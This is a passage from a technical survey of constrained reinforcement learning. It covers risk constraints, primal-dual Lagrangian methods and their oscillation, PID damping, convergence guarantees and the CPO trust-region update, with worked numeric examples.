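where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The value-at-risk is a minimising $\nu$. In the two-action example at $p=0.3$, the worst 10% of runs all cost 1, so the CVaR at level 0.9 is 1 although the expected cost is 0.3. To bring the CVaR down to 0.3, the agent must reduce $p$ to 0.03.

For a CVaR limit of $d$, the gradient of the Lagrangian at a given $\nu$ becomes

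$$\nabla J_R-\frac{\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[(C-\nu)^+\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The program multiplies the score of every action in a run by the excess of the run's total cost over $\nu$. It can't simply drop the costs that came before an action, as REINFORCE does, because they help determine whether the total exceeds $\nu$. Only runs whose total exceeds $\nu$ contribute to the risk term. When $\alpha=0.95$ and $\nu$ is near the value-at-risk, only about one run in twenty does so, and the estimate therefore needs many runs.

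Chow and colleagues also recover the usual form of the theorem by adding the cost accumulated so far to the state. The excess over $\nu$ then becomes a single cost at the end of the run. Its expected value is an ordinary expected cost in the enlarged problem, so critics can learn it step by step. The larger state also helps because an agent that has already incurred high costs may need to act more cautiously than one in the same situation with none. The algorithms adjust $\nu$ along with the policy and $\lambda$, and Chow and colleagues prove that the algorithms converge to locally optimal policies.

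The same enlargement of the state turns a limit on the probability that $C$ reaches some threshold into an ordinary limit on expected cost, where each run that reaches the threshold incurs a cost of 1 at its end. When the bad outcome is a single event, the state may not need to record past costs. In the bridge problem, a cost of 1 on the first crossing of the unsafe bridge makes the expected undiscounted cost equal to the probability of crossing it.

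Spooner and Savani limit an additive upper bound on risk, which avoids both whole-run estimates and a larger state. They measure risk by the expected shortfall of the return $G$ below a target $\tau$, $\mathbb{E}[(\tau-G)^+]$. Since $(x+y)^+\le x^++y^+$, the shortfall of a whole run is at most the discounted sum of its shortfalls at individual steps, with the target divided among the steps. That sum satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation, so the policy gradient theorem and compatible critics apply directly. However, the limit may be stricter than intended because the bound can exceed the true shortfall. For example, with targets of 0 and no discount, a loss of 1 followed by a gain of 1 counts as a shortfall of 1, although the total return is 0. In a simulated portfolio problem, loosening the limit on the bound raised both the average return and the true shortfall, so limiting the bound did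 control the true shortfall.

### Different discount factors

Even an ordinary expected cost needs separate treatment if its discount differs from that of the reward. A designer might discount future profit but count a future injury as heavily as an immediate one. With $\gamma$ for reward and $\gamma_C$ for cost, the gradient of the Lagrangian is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big(\gamma^t\,Q_R^\pi(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,\gamma_C^t\,Q_C^\pi(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

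When the reward and cost discounts differ, the theorem still holds for each part of the Lagrangian, but no single mixed reward $r-\lambda c$ has the combined gradient. The program needs two critics, each with its own discount, and a compatible critic must be fitted under the visitation distribution that matches its discount. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\gamma_C=1$, a step that comes 200 moves into an episode has a weight of about 0.13 in the reward gradient and 1 in the cost gradient.

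Training with a single discount and rescaling the limit only roughly approximates a constraint on undiscounted cost. Bossens trained with discounted costs and multiplied the limit by $T/\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t$ to evaluate undiscounted totals over $T$ steps. For $T=200$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this turns a limit of 3 into about 6.9. The conversion is exact if costs arrive at a constant rate, but a policy that incurs most of its cost late can satisfy the discounted limit and exceed the undiscounted one.

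The zero-gap proof also no longer applies when the discounts differ, because each discount produces its own set of expected visits and one stationary policy has to determine them all. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites Eugene Feinberg's 2000 result that deciding whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard with $m$ states and $2m-1$ limits that all have different discounts. With a common discount, the linear program settles the same question efficiently.

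## Learning the Lagrange multiplier alongside the policy

In the two-action example, no fixed value of the multiplier λ leads to the optimal policy, so the algorithm has to adjust λ as it learns. A primal-dual method raises λ while the policy's cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below the limit. The policy parameters θ are the primal variables, and λ is the dual variable.

### The loop as an algorithm

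With critics for reward and cost, the method repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Move both critics towards the observed values, with step size $\alpha^w_k$.
3. Move θ up the gradient of the Lagrangian, using the critics' advantage estimates $\hat A_R$ and $\hat A_C$:
$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha^\theta_k\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big[\hat A_R(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,\hat A_C(s_t,a_t)\big].$$
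4. Move λ by the measured excess cost, and clip it at zero:
$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\alpha^\lambda_k(\hat J_C-d)\}.$$

Without the clipping, λ could become negative and reward the agent for incurring costs. The estimate $\hat J_C$ can be the average cost of the recorded episodes or the cost critic's value at the starting states. *A Policy Gradient Approach for Finite Horizon Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Guin and Bhatnagar, 2022) uses the critic for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

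Most analyses also cap λ. If some policy $\bar\pi$ keeps its cost at least ξ below the limit, the optimal multiplier is at most $(J^*-J_R(\bar\pi))/\xi$. In the two-action example, "always slow" gets zero reward and has ξ = 0.3, so the bound is 0.3/0.3 = 1, which equals λ*.

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO; Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) is a well-known version of the loop. It trains a single critic on the mixed reward $r-\lambda c$ but updates λ from direct measurements of the constrained quantity, which therefore doesn't have to be a discounted sum. For instance, it can be a robot's average motor torque over an episode, with discounted torque used only to guide the policy.

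Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on six simulated robots with average torque limited to 25%. With a fixed penalty of 0.1, average torque was 32.8% on one robot, well over the limit, and 13.9% on another, which then earned almost no reward. With RCPO, average torque ended between 15.2% and 26.7%, slightly over the limit on three robots. On one robot, Walker2d, the fixed penalty of 0.1 led to less torque and more reward than RCPO. The main advantage of learning λ was not having to find a new penalty for each robot.

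### Three timescales

Each part of the loop depends on the others. The critics estimate the values of a policy that keeps changing, and the policy responds to a price that keeps changing. The classical proofs separate them by speed, with the critics fastest and the multiplier slowest. The step sizes must satisfy

$$\sum_k\alpha_k=\infty,\qquad\sum_k\alpha_k^2<\infty\quad\text{for each of the three},\qquad \frac{\alpha^\theta_k}{\alpha^w_k}\to0,\qquad\frac{\alpha^\lambda_k}{\alpha^\theta_k}\to0.$$

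For example, $k^{-0.6}$, $k^{-0.8}$ and $k^{-1}$ satisfy these conditions. By the 10,000th update, the critics' step size is about 40 times the multiplier's.

With this separation of timescales, the policy and the multiplier are almost constant while the critics converge. On the policy's timescale, the critics are already accurate and λ is almost constant, so updating θ is approximately gradient ascent on the Lagrangian for a fixed λ. On the multiplier's timescale, the policy has already adapted to the current λ. By the envelope theorem, the slope of the dual function is therefore $d-J_C$ at the adapted policy, with no extra term for how the policy responds to λ. Raising λ in proportion to the excess cost $J_C-d$ is thus gradient descent on the dual function.

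Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, introduced this approach for long-run average costs, using lookup tables instead of function approximation. Bhatnagar (2010), in *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation*, extended it to function approximation, discounted costs and several constraints. His actor estimated gradients by perturbing all the parameters at random and comparing the results, instead of using the policy gradient theorem. Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan (2012), in *An Online Actor–Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, returned to average costs with a policy gradient actor, and tested the algorithm on routing in a queueing network with limits on average queue lengths. The 2010 and 2012 papers both prove that their algorithms converge with probability 1 to a locally optimal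 solution.

Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a feasible policy, though not necessarily an optimal one, if every local minimum of the discounted guiding cost satisfies the real constraint. A robot that can always reduce its torque to zero by following the gradient meets this condition, but in other problems the condition is hard to check.

These results don't establish how long convergence takes or how far the policy may exceed the cost limit in the meantime. The argument also requires that the policy converge to a point that changes continuously with λ. This fails in the two-action example, where the best policy jumps from "always fast" to "always slow" as λ passes 1.

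### Why the loop oscillates

With exact gradients and very small, equal steps, the updates in the two-action example follow

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=(1-\lambda)\,p(1-p),\qquad\frac{d\lambda}{dt}=p-0.3.$$

Suppose that $p=0.3$, the optimum, but λ is still 0. Cost carries no penalty, so $p$ rises above the limit, which makes λ rise too. When λ reaches 1, $p$ stops rising, but it is well above the limit, so λ keeps increasing and drives $p$ down. By the time $p$ is back at 0.3, λ is far above 1, and $p$ falls much too low. λ then declines until the cycle starts again.

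These cycles do not die out, because the quantity

$$\tfrac12(\lambda-1)^2+0.4\,\theta+0.7\,e^{\theta}+0.3\,e^{-\theta}$$

stays constant along the path, which is therefore a closed loop around $(p,\lambda)=(0.3,1)$. From the start just described, λ swings between 0 and 2 and $p$ between about 0.15 and 0.55. At its worst, the policy's expected cost is almost twice the limit. A run that begins at $p=0.5$ and $\lambda=0$ ends up on the same loop, because clipping λ at zero cuts off the rest of its larger swing.

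Near the centre, the two equations describe a simple oscillator with frequency $p(1-p)=0.21$, so a small cycle takes $2\pi/0.21\approx30$ time units. λ changes at rate $p-0.3$ and returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so $p$ must average exactly 0.3 over the cycle. The average policy is therefore optimal, although the current policy is optimal only at the instants when $p$ passes through 0.3.

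Finite step sizes can make oscillations in θ and λ grow. If each update uses the other variable's old value and both step sizes are 1, a small oscillation grows by a factor of about 1.9 per cycle. With step sizes of 0.1, it grows by 7% per cycle. If the update to λ instead uses the new θ, small oscillations neither grow nor shrink.

Slowing the multiplier λ, as the three-timescale theory prescribes, doesn't help here either, because the policy has more time to overshoot before λ catches up. If λ moves at a tenth of the speed, a small cycle takes about 95 time units, and $p$ swings between 0.04 and 0.87 from the same start.

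Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed the same pattern on a simulated four-legged robot. Cost and multiplier rose and fell a quarter of a cycle apart, and a faster multiplier made the swings shorter and smaller. Building on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, they combine the two updates into one equation. In the present notation, with a multiplier speed of $K_I$, it is

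$$\ddot\theta-(\nabla^2L)\,\dot\theta+K_I\,(J_C-d)\,\nabla J_C=0,$$

where dots are time derivatives and $\nabla^2L$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the Lagrangian in θ. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit. The middle term acts as friction if the Lagrangian curves downwards. In the two-action example the Lagrangian is flat at λ = 1, so there is no friction near the optimum. Similar ties at λ* occur whenever the optimal policy has to randomise.

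### Damping the multiplier

In control engineering, the ordinary update of λ is an integral controller, which responds to the accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues add the two other terms of a standard PID controller, one proportional to the current error and one based on its rate of change. With excess cost $\Delta_k=\hat J_C-d$ at update $k$, their rule is

$$I_k=(I_{k-1}+\Delta_k)^+,\qquad\lambda_k=\big(K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,(\hat J_{C,k}-\hat J_{C,k-1})^+\big)^+.$$

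Setting $K_P=K_D=0$ gives back the ordinary method. The proportional term raises λ as soon as cost exceeds the limit and removes the extra charge as soon as cost is back within it. It adds friction of $K_P\nabla J_C\nabla J_C^\top$ to the oscillator equation. In the two-action example, with $K_I=1$ and no derivative term, small deviations $x=p-0.3$ then follow

$$\ddot x+0.0441\,K_P\,\dot x+0.0441\,x=0.$$

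With $K_P=1$, each cycle is about half the size of the one before. With $K_P$ at about 9.5 or more, the policy returns to the optimum without oscillating. The integral term is still necessary because the optimal policy needs a multiplier of 1 at the cost limit, where the proportional term is zero.

The derivative term acts only while cost is rising. In the example, it lowers the peak but does not by itself make small cycles die out. In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, it prevented overshoot and made the cost approach its limit more slowly, which would give someone monitoring a real system more time to intervene.

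They compared these controllers on simulated robots that had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. A fast integral term alone also removed the oscillations, but λ jumped between extremes in response to noise, and the agent earned less reward. Adding the proportional term damped the cost oscillations when the integral term was moderately fast, and it kept rewards high over a wide range of settings.

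A large λ makes the policy update very large, so they also divided the gradient by $1+\lambda$. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies λ* by 10, so a controller tuned for the original rewards is too slow for the scaled ones. When they rescaled the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, learning was almost identical with rewards scaled up or down by a factor of 10.

*Sauté RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between the PID rule and an ordinary multiplier, even after substantial tuning. The paper's own method tracks the remaining cost budget as part of the state. On one task with a simulated car, the PID version had a lower average cost than the ordinary multiplier (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile across runs (83 against 64).

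### Guarantees for the average policy

Because of this oscillation, many finite-time results bound the average over all policies produced during training. In *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) analyse a loop that updates θ with the natural gradient. For a softmax policy with one parameter per state and action, this update is the same multiplicative update as in the unconstrained case, with $A_R-\lambda A_C$ in place of $A_R$.

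They assume exact values, rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step, and a policy with slack ξ. After $T$ updates with suitable constant steps,

$$\frac1T\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\big(J^*-J_R(\pi_k)\big)\le\frac{7}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T},\qquad\Big[\frac1T\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)\Big]^+\le\frac{2/\xi+4\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T}.$$

The numbers of states and actions do not appear in these bounds. But at γ = 0.99, the first bound guarantees an average loss of at most 1 only after 4.9 billion updates. The corresponding result of Agarwal and colleagues, which has no cost limit, needs 20,000. Both figures are upper bounds, and actual runs may be much faster. For the ordinary gradient, Ding and colleagues prove only a rate of $T^{-1/4}$, and the bound grows with the numbers of states and actions. They also require an initial policy whose reward is at least the constrained optimum.

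In the second bound, excess cost at one update can cancel slack at another. In the two-action example, the natural gradient still circles, with a period of about 14 time units, but its average cost still converges to 0.3. To use such a guarantee, a program can store all its policies and pick one at random at the start of each episode. The expected reward and cost of this mixture are the averages in the bounds. Averaging the parameters θ, or the action probabilities in a problem with several steps, generally gives a policy with a different reward and cost.

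Learning from samples adds further errors. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2021), in *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm*, study lookup tables updated from a single continuing run. They assume that the influence of the starting state fades quickly under every policy, and show that the error after $K$ samples is on the order of $K^{-1/6}$, so reaching an error of δ takes on the order of $\delta^{-6}$ samples.

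Their violation bound includes each policy's excess without subtracting slack, so it would rule out lasting oscillations. The two-action example appears to contradict this bound. As $K$ grows, their step sizes make the updates follow the continuous-time cycle more closely and for more turns, and the excess alone does not average to zero. A bound on the net violation, in which slack cancels excess, would be consistent with the example.

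Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, study parameterised policies with long-run average rewards. They bound both the total shortfall in reward and the total excess cost over $T$ steps by order $T^{4/5}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the bounds on the per-step averages fall as $T^{-1/5}$. Their result, too, requires the effect of the starting state to fade over time.

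Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic … Algorithms*, return to the classical loop with a linear critic. With step sizes of order $k^{-0.4}$, $k^{-0.6}$ and $k^{-1}$, the squared length of the Lagrangian's gradient in θ falls below ε plus a term for the critic's approximation error at some point within about $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ samples. This rate is much faster than the other sampled rates, but the guarantee is much weaker. In the two-action example, this gradient is zero at λ = 1 for every $p$, including policies whose cost is three times the limit.

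One of their assumptions also cannot hold when the policy has more than one parameter. It requires each individual score vector to have a nonzero component in every direction of parameter space, but any vector is perpendicular to some direction. They use this assumption to keep the estimated Fisher matrix invertible in the natural-gradient version.

### Guarantees for the final policy

Designers usually want to deploy the last policy rather than a mixture of thousands. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove that the policy itself converges under two modified loops, both of which update θ and λ at the same speed.

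The first adds a bonus for randomness (entropy) to the policy's objective, with weight τ, and shrinks λ slightly at every update. In the two-action example with the natural gradient, the continuous-time equations become

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=1-\lambda-\tau\theta,\qquad\frac{d\lambda}{dt}=p-0.3-\tau\lambda.$$

The new terms damp the cycles, and each value of λ now has a single best policy, which changes smoothly with λ. But the loop settles at a slightly different point. With τ = 0.01, small cycles shrink by about 13% per turn and $p$ converges to 0.31. With τ = 0.08, they shrink by almost two-thirds per turn, but $p$ converges to 0.38. A program can compensate by training with a tighter limit than the real one.

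Bringing both the loss of reward and the excess cost below ε requires τ of order $\epsilon^2$ and a step size of order $\epsilon^4$. This gives a bound of order $\epsilon^{-6}$ updates, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $\epsilon^{-2}$ for the average policy of the unregularised natural-gradient loop. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves last-iterate convergence of a similar regularised scheme for any number of cost limits, again with exact values.

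The second loop is "optimistic", meaning that it uses the latest gradient to predict the next position and then takes the real step using the gradient at that predicted point. When no boundary interferes, this is equivalent to stepping along twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which adjusts the update in advance for the turn of the cycle. In the two-action example, with steps of 1 for θ and λ, the loop halves the size of a small cycle on each turn, whereas simultaneous plain steps nearly double it. The loop has no bias because it leaves the objective unchanged.

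Ding and colleagues prove that the optimistic loop's distance from the set of solutions shrinks by a constant factor per update, so the number of updates needed to reach a distance of $\epsilon$ grows only with a power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. They assume that values are exact, that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, and that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often. The factor depends on the problem and can be very close to 1 when there are many states or some starting states are rare.

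In their small numerical test, the unregularised natural-gradient loop was still oscillating at the end, and its last policy broke the limit. The optimistic loop hardly oscillated and reached the highest reward. The regularised loop met the limit with slightly less reward. PID control also removed the oscillation but reached a much lower reward, in contrast to the results of Stooke and colleagues with neural networks.

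### What remains with general policies

When the policy has fewer parameters than there are states and actions, the compatible critic usually cannot represent the mixed advantages $A_R-\lambda A_C$ exactly. Ding and colleagues retain the $1/\sqrt T$ rate for the average policy, both with softmax policies over linear features and with general smooth policies, but only up to an approximation error that more training doesn't remove. As in the unconstrained theory, the critic has to be accurate on states that the optimal policy visits as well as those the current policy visits.

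Regularisation magnifies this error because the last-iterate bound for linear features multiplies the error terms by $2/\tau$, and τ must be small for the final policy to be nearly optimal. The 2023 analysis by Ding and colleagues therefore requires the critic's mean squared errors to be of order $\epsilon^8$. For a target of ε = 0.1 that is $10^{-8}$, up to constants, which is lower than most learned critics achieve.

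Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, treat continuous states and actions and several cost limits. Their loop, C-PG, regularises only the multiplier, with weight ω, and updates λ after the policy. For a given policy the best multiplier is then the excess cost divided by ω, so in effect the loop maximises

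$$J_R-\frac{1}{2\omega}\big((J_C-d)^+\big)^2.$$

In the two-action example the maximum is at $p=0.3+\omega$. A smaller ω brings the policy closer to the limit but makes the objective harder to maximize.

The main assumption, gradient domination, is that the Lagrangian's gradient in θ can be small only where the Lagrangian is close to its best value. This rules out the plateaus and poor local optima that ordinary policy gradients can run into. If ω is of order ε and gradients are estimated from samples, the last policy comes within order ε of the optimum after between $\epsilon^{-4}$ and $\epsilon^{-6}$ updates, depending on how strong the domination is. If the Fisher matrix is well conditioned, the assumption holds approximately for general policies, leaving an error of order $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$ is the compatible critic's mean squared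 error under the optimal policy.

C-PG trains a policy that adds random noise to the actions or parameters of a deterministic controller. The designer switches the noise off before deployment, since applications often need predictable behaviour. Montenegro and colleagues give conditions under which the resulting controller converges to the best deterministic one.

This is consistent with the earlier examples in which deterministic policies performed badly, because an agent that controls its speed continuously may be able to choose a speed whose cost is exactly 0.3. One of the conditions is that a saddle point exists, meaning a policy and a multiplier that are each optimal given the other. The two-action problem has no saddle point when policies must be deterministic.

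An earlier algorithm, D-PGPD, learns a deterministic policy directly and relies on randomness in the environment for exploration. According to Montenegro and colleagues, its guarantee covers a single cost limit and requires on the order of $\epsilon^{-18}$ samples.

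## Solving for the multiplier inside a trust region

A primal-dual loop carries λ over from one update to the next and adjusts it only after the policy has violated the constraint. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm by Achiam and colleagues, computes λ afresh at every update. CPO predicts how a small change in the policy would affect reward and cost, then takes the change with the highest predicted reward among those that stay close to the current policy and keep the predicted cost within the limit. It must make these predictions from the current policy's data because it has not yet run the new policy.

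### Comparing two policies

An identity from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, gives the exact difference between a new policy $\pi'$ and the current policy $\pi$:

$$J_R(\pi')-J_R(\pi)=\sum_s\rho^{\pi'}(s)\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\,A_R^\pi(s,a).$$

The advantages belong to the old policy, while the states and actions are those of the new one. To derive it, add and subtract $\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)Q_R^\pi(s,a)$ in the difference of the two state values. The Bellman equation then gives

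$$V_R^{\pi'}(s)-V_R^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)A_R^\pi(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_{\pi'}(s'\mid s)\big[V_R^{\pi'}(s')-V_R^\pi(s')\big].$$

The same difference appears on the right-hand side, one step later. The lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma* substitutes the equation into itself repeatedly, as in the proof of the policy gradient theorem. Averaging over starting states then gives the identity, and replacing $r$ with $c$ gives the version for costs.

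If the probabilities in Nota and Thomas's two-step problem change from $p_1,p_2$ to $q_1,q_2$, the new policy's expected advantage is $\gamma p_2(q_1-p_1)$ in the first state and $q_2-p_2$ in the second. The new policy visits the second state with weight $\gamma q_1$, so the weighted sum is $\gamma q_1q_2-\gamma p_1p_2$, which is the true difference in expected return.

### A surrogate from the old policy's states

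The identity cannot be used directly to choose $\pi'$, because $\rho^{\pi'}$ is unknown until the new policy runs. CPO substitutes the old visitation distribution. For cost, this gives the surrogate

$$L_C(\pi')=J_C(\pi)+\sum_s\rho^\pi(s)\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\,A_C^\pi(s,a).$$

A program can estimate the surrogate's sum from recorded steps by weighting each advantage by $\pi'(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$. At $\pi'=\pi$ the sum is zero, so the surrogate equals the true cost. Its gradient there is $\sum_s\rho^\pi(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid s)A_C^\pi(s,a)$, which is the policy gradient $\nabla J_C$. Because the surrogate matches the true cost in both value and gradient at the current policy, its error is second order in the policy change. In the two-step problem the error is $\gamma(q_1-p_1)(q_2-p_2)$, the discounted product of the two changes.

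To bound the error in general, let $M_C=\max_s|\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)A_C^\pi(s,a)|$ be the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The error is at most $M_C$ times the total change in visits. Achiam and colleagues bound that change using the identity

$$\rho^{\pi'}-\rho^\pi=\gamma\,(I-\gamma P_{\pi'})^{-1}(P_{\pi'}-P_\pi)\,\rho^\pi.$$

Here the matrix $P_{\pi'}-P_\pi$ collects the visits that the new policy redirects in one step, and the inverse adds up their later consequences. These last at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ discounted steps, so

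$$\big|J_C(\pi')-L_C(\pi')\big|\le\frac{\gamma M_C}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\rho^\pi(s)\sum_a\big|\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big|.$$

This bound depends on the average change in the policy over the states that the old policy visits, which can be estimated from samples, whereas earlier bounds depended on the largest change at any state.

Trust-region methods measure the change in a policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\log[\pi'(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)]$, averaged over the old policy's states. If this average is at most δ, Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the change in probabilities by the square root of twice the divergence, gives

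$$J_C(\pi')\le L_C(\pi')+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,M_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

A policy whose surrogate cost is at most $d$ can therefore exceed the limit by no more than the last term. The loss of reward has a similar bound.

### The update

CPO extends Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an earlier algorithm for problems without cost limits, by adding the surrogate cost constraint. For a neural network even this problem is expensive to solve exactly, so CPO approximates it for a small parameter step $u=\theta-\theta_k$. Let $g=\nabla J_R$, $b=\nabla J_C$, and let $\Delta_k=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ be the current excess cost, which is negative when the policy has slack. The problem becomes

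$$\max_u\;g^\top u\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Delta_k+b^\top u\le0,\qquad\tfrac12u^\top Hu\le\delta.$$

Reward and cost are linear in $u$. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at $u=0$, so the first non-zero term in its expansion is quadratic, with matrix $H=(1-\gamma)F$, a multiple of the Fisher matrix $F$.

The problem has thousands of unknowns, but its dual has only one multiplier for each cost limit and one for the trust region. Attaching λ to the cost limit and setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

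$$u=\alpha\,H^{-1}(g-\lambda b),$$

where the step size α is the inverse of the trust region's multiplier. The direction is the natural gradient of the Lagrangian. With a single cost limit, three numbers determine α and λ:

$$G_{RR}=g^\top H^{-1}g,\qquad G_{RC}=g^\top H^{-1}b,\qquad G_{CC}=b^\top H^{-1}b.$$

If the best step without a cost limit already keeps the predicted cost within $d$, then $\lambda=0$ and $\alpha=\sqrt{2\delta/G_{RR}}$, as in TRPO. If both constraints bind, solving the two equations gives

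$$\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta-\Delta_k^2/G_{CC}}{G_{RR}-G_{RC}^2/G_{CC}}},\qquad\lambda=\frac{G_{RC}+\Delta_k/\alpha}{G_{CC}}.$$

When the policy is at the cost limit, $\lambda=G_{RC}/G_{CC}$. This multiplier removes the part of the reward step that would change the cost, so the policy moves along the limit. The multiplier is smaller if the policy is below the limit and larger if it is above.

Computing these numbers requires $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$. The policy network for the four-legged robot in the CPO experiments has about 4,500 parameters, so $H$ has about 20 million entries. CPO avoids forming or inverting $H$ by using the conjugate gradient method, which solves $Hx=g$ approximately by repeatedly multiplying vectors by $H$. Automatic differentiation can compute each product directly from the KL divergence.

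CPO then uses the recorded data to estimate the surrogate cost and the KL divergence for the proposed step, without the linear and quadratic approximations. If either exceeds its limit, a backtracking line search shortens the step by a fixed factor until both constraints hold. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes CPO as more mathematically structured than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, but more complex to implement.

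Estimation errors can still push the policy over the limit. Within the trust region, the largest predicted reduction in cost is $\sqrt{2\delta\,G_{CC}}$. If $\Delta_k$ is greater than this, no allowed step satisfies the constraint, and CPO ignores reward and takes the step that reduces cost fastest:

$$u=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{G_{CC}}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

When the cost limit is zero, the policy may need this recovery step at almost every update and so learn little about the task. *SB-TRPO* (2025) requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. With a fraction of 1, it behaves like CPO.

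### One step in the two-action example

Suppose the probability of "fast" is $p=0.2$. Then $g=b=H=0.16$ and the slack is 0.1. The cost constraint is $0.16u\le0.1$, or $u\le0.625$. The episode ends after the first step, so the surrogate is exact, and all the error comes from the approximations in $u$.

With δ = 0.01, the trust region allows $u\le\sqrt{0.02/0.16}\approx0.354$ and is the tighter constraint. Since the cost limit does not bind, λ = 0, and the step raises $p$ to about 0.263. The exact KL divergence is 0.0114, slightly over 0.01, so a strict line search would shorten the step. Multiplying the step by 0.8 gives $p\approx0.249$.

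With δ = 0.05, the trust region allows $u\le0.791$, and the cost limit binds at $u=0.625$. The linear prediction there is $p=0.3$, exactly at the limit, but $p$ is convex in θ here, so the true value is about 0.318. The line search is now needed to satisfy the limit. Multiplying the step by 0.8 gives $p\approx0.292$, and later updates approach 0.3 from below.

In this second case the multiplier is exactly 1, its optimal value, and at that value the Lagrangian gives no direction for the step. CPO instead uses the constraint to determine the step, by finding the point where predicted cost equals $d$.

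If the policy starts above the limit, at $p=0.5$ with δ = 0.01, the cost exceeds the limit by 0.2, but the trust region permits a predicted reduction of only 0.07. Two recovery steps bring $p$ to 0.430 and then 0.362. The constraint is then feasible, and an ordinary update takes $p$ to 0.3025. This is still slightly above the limit, and the line search cannot correct it because a shorter step would leave the cost higher. The next update removes almost all of the remaining excess.

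### How much the guarantee allows

The bound on excess cost is the basis for CPO's claim to near-constraint satisfaction throughout training. Its numbers are very large. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the allowed excess is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times0.99}{0.01^2}\,M_C\approx1{,}400\,M_C.$$

If the cost is between 0 and 1 at every step, the total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless $M_C$ is below about 0.07. $M_C$ shrinks as the policy update gets smaller, because the old policy's advantages average to zero in every state. But $M_C$ can still be 0.07 when the new policy shifts 7% of its probability in each state, the average shift that this KL limit permits, and the choice of action never changes future cost by more than 1. The bound then allows an excess of about 99. Reducing the factor of 1,400 to 1 would require a KL limit of about $5\times10^{-9}$.

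Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and cost limits between 0.1 and 10 in their experiments. This value of γ raises the factor to about 5,600. The bound also assumes that the advantages and costs are exact and that a feasible step exists. The accompanying reward guarantee requires the current policy to be within the cost limit, because its proof relies on being allowed to leave the policy unchanged.

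The two-step problem shows how loose the bound can be. When both probabilities rise from 0.5 to 0.6 at γ = 0.99, the surrogate's error is 0.0099, but the bound on it before the KL step is 2.96, even though no policy in this problem can earn more than 0.99. The bound is this loose because it allows every redirected visit to affect the return for a hundred steps, while the episode ends after two.

Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that does guarantee feasibility and non-decreasing reward, given exact values and a feasible start. It subtracts a multiple of the square root of the KL divergence from the predicted reward and adds another multiple to the predicted cost. They rejected it because the penalties are large when γ is near 1 and the steps may be too small. The update can even leave the policy unchanged. For short steps, the square root grows in proportion to the length of the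 step, as the predicted gain does, so a penalty with a fixed coefficient can outweigh the gain at every length.

For long-run average cost, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ makes the bound infinite. *ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024) replaces it with a constant based on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. This constant is the largest value of $(1-\ell)^{-1/2}$ over all eigenvalues $\ell \neq 1$ of any policy's transition matrix. The square root makes the constant too small. Suppose there are two states, and the action "stay" moves to the other state with probability 0.01 and "switch" with probability 0.99. A policy that always chooses "stay" spends half its time in each state. If the policy instead chooses "switch" 1% of the time in the first state, its share of time there falls by 16 percentage points, but the inequality allows a change of only 3.5 percentage points, compared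 with 25 without the square root.

### Experiments with simulated robots

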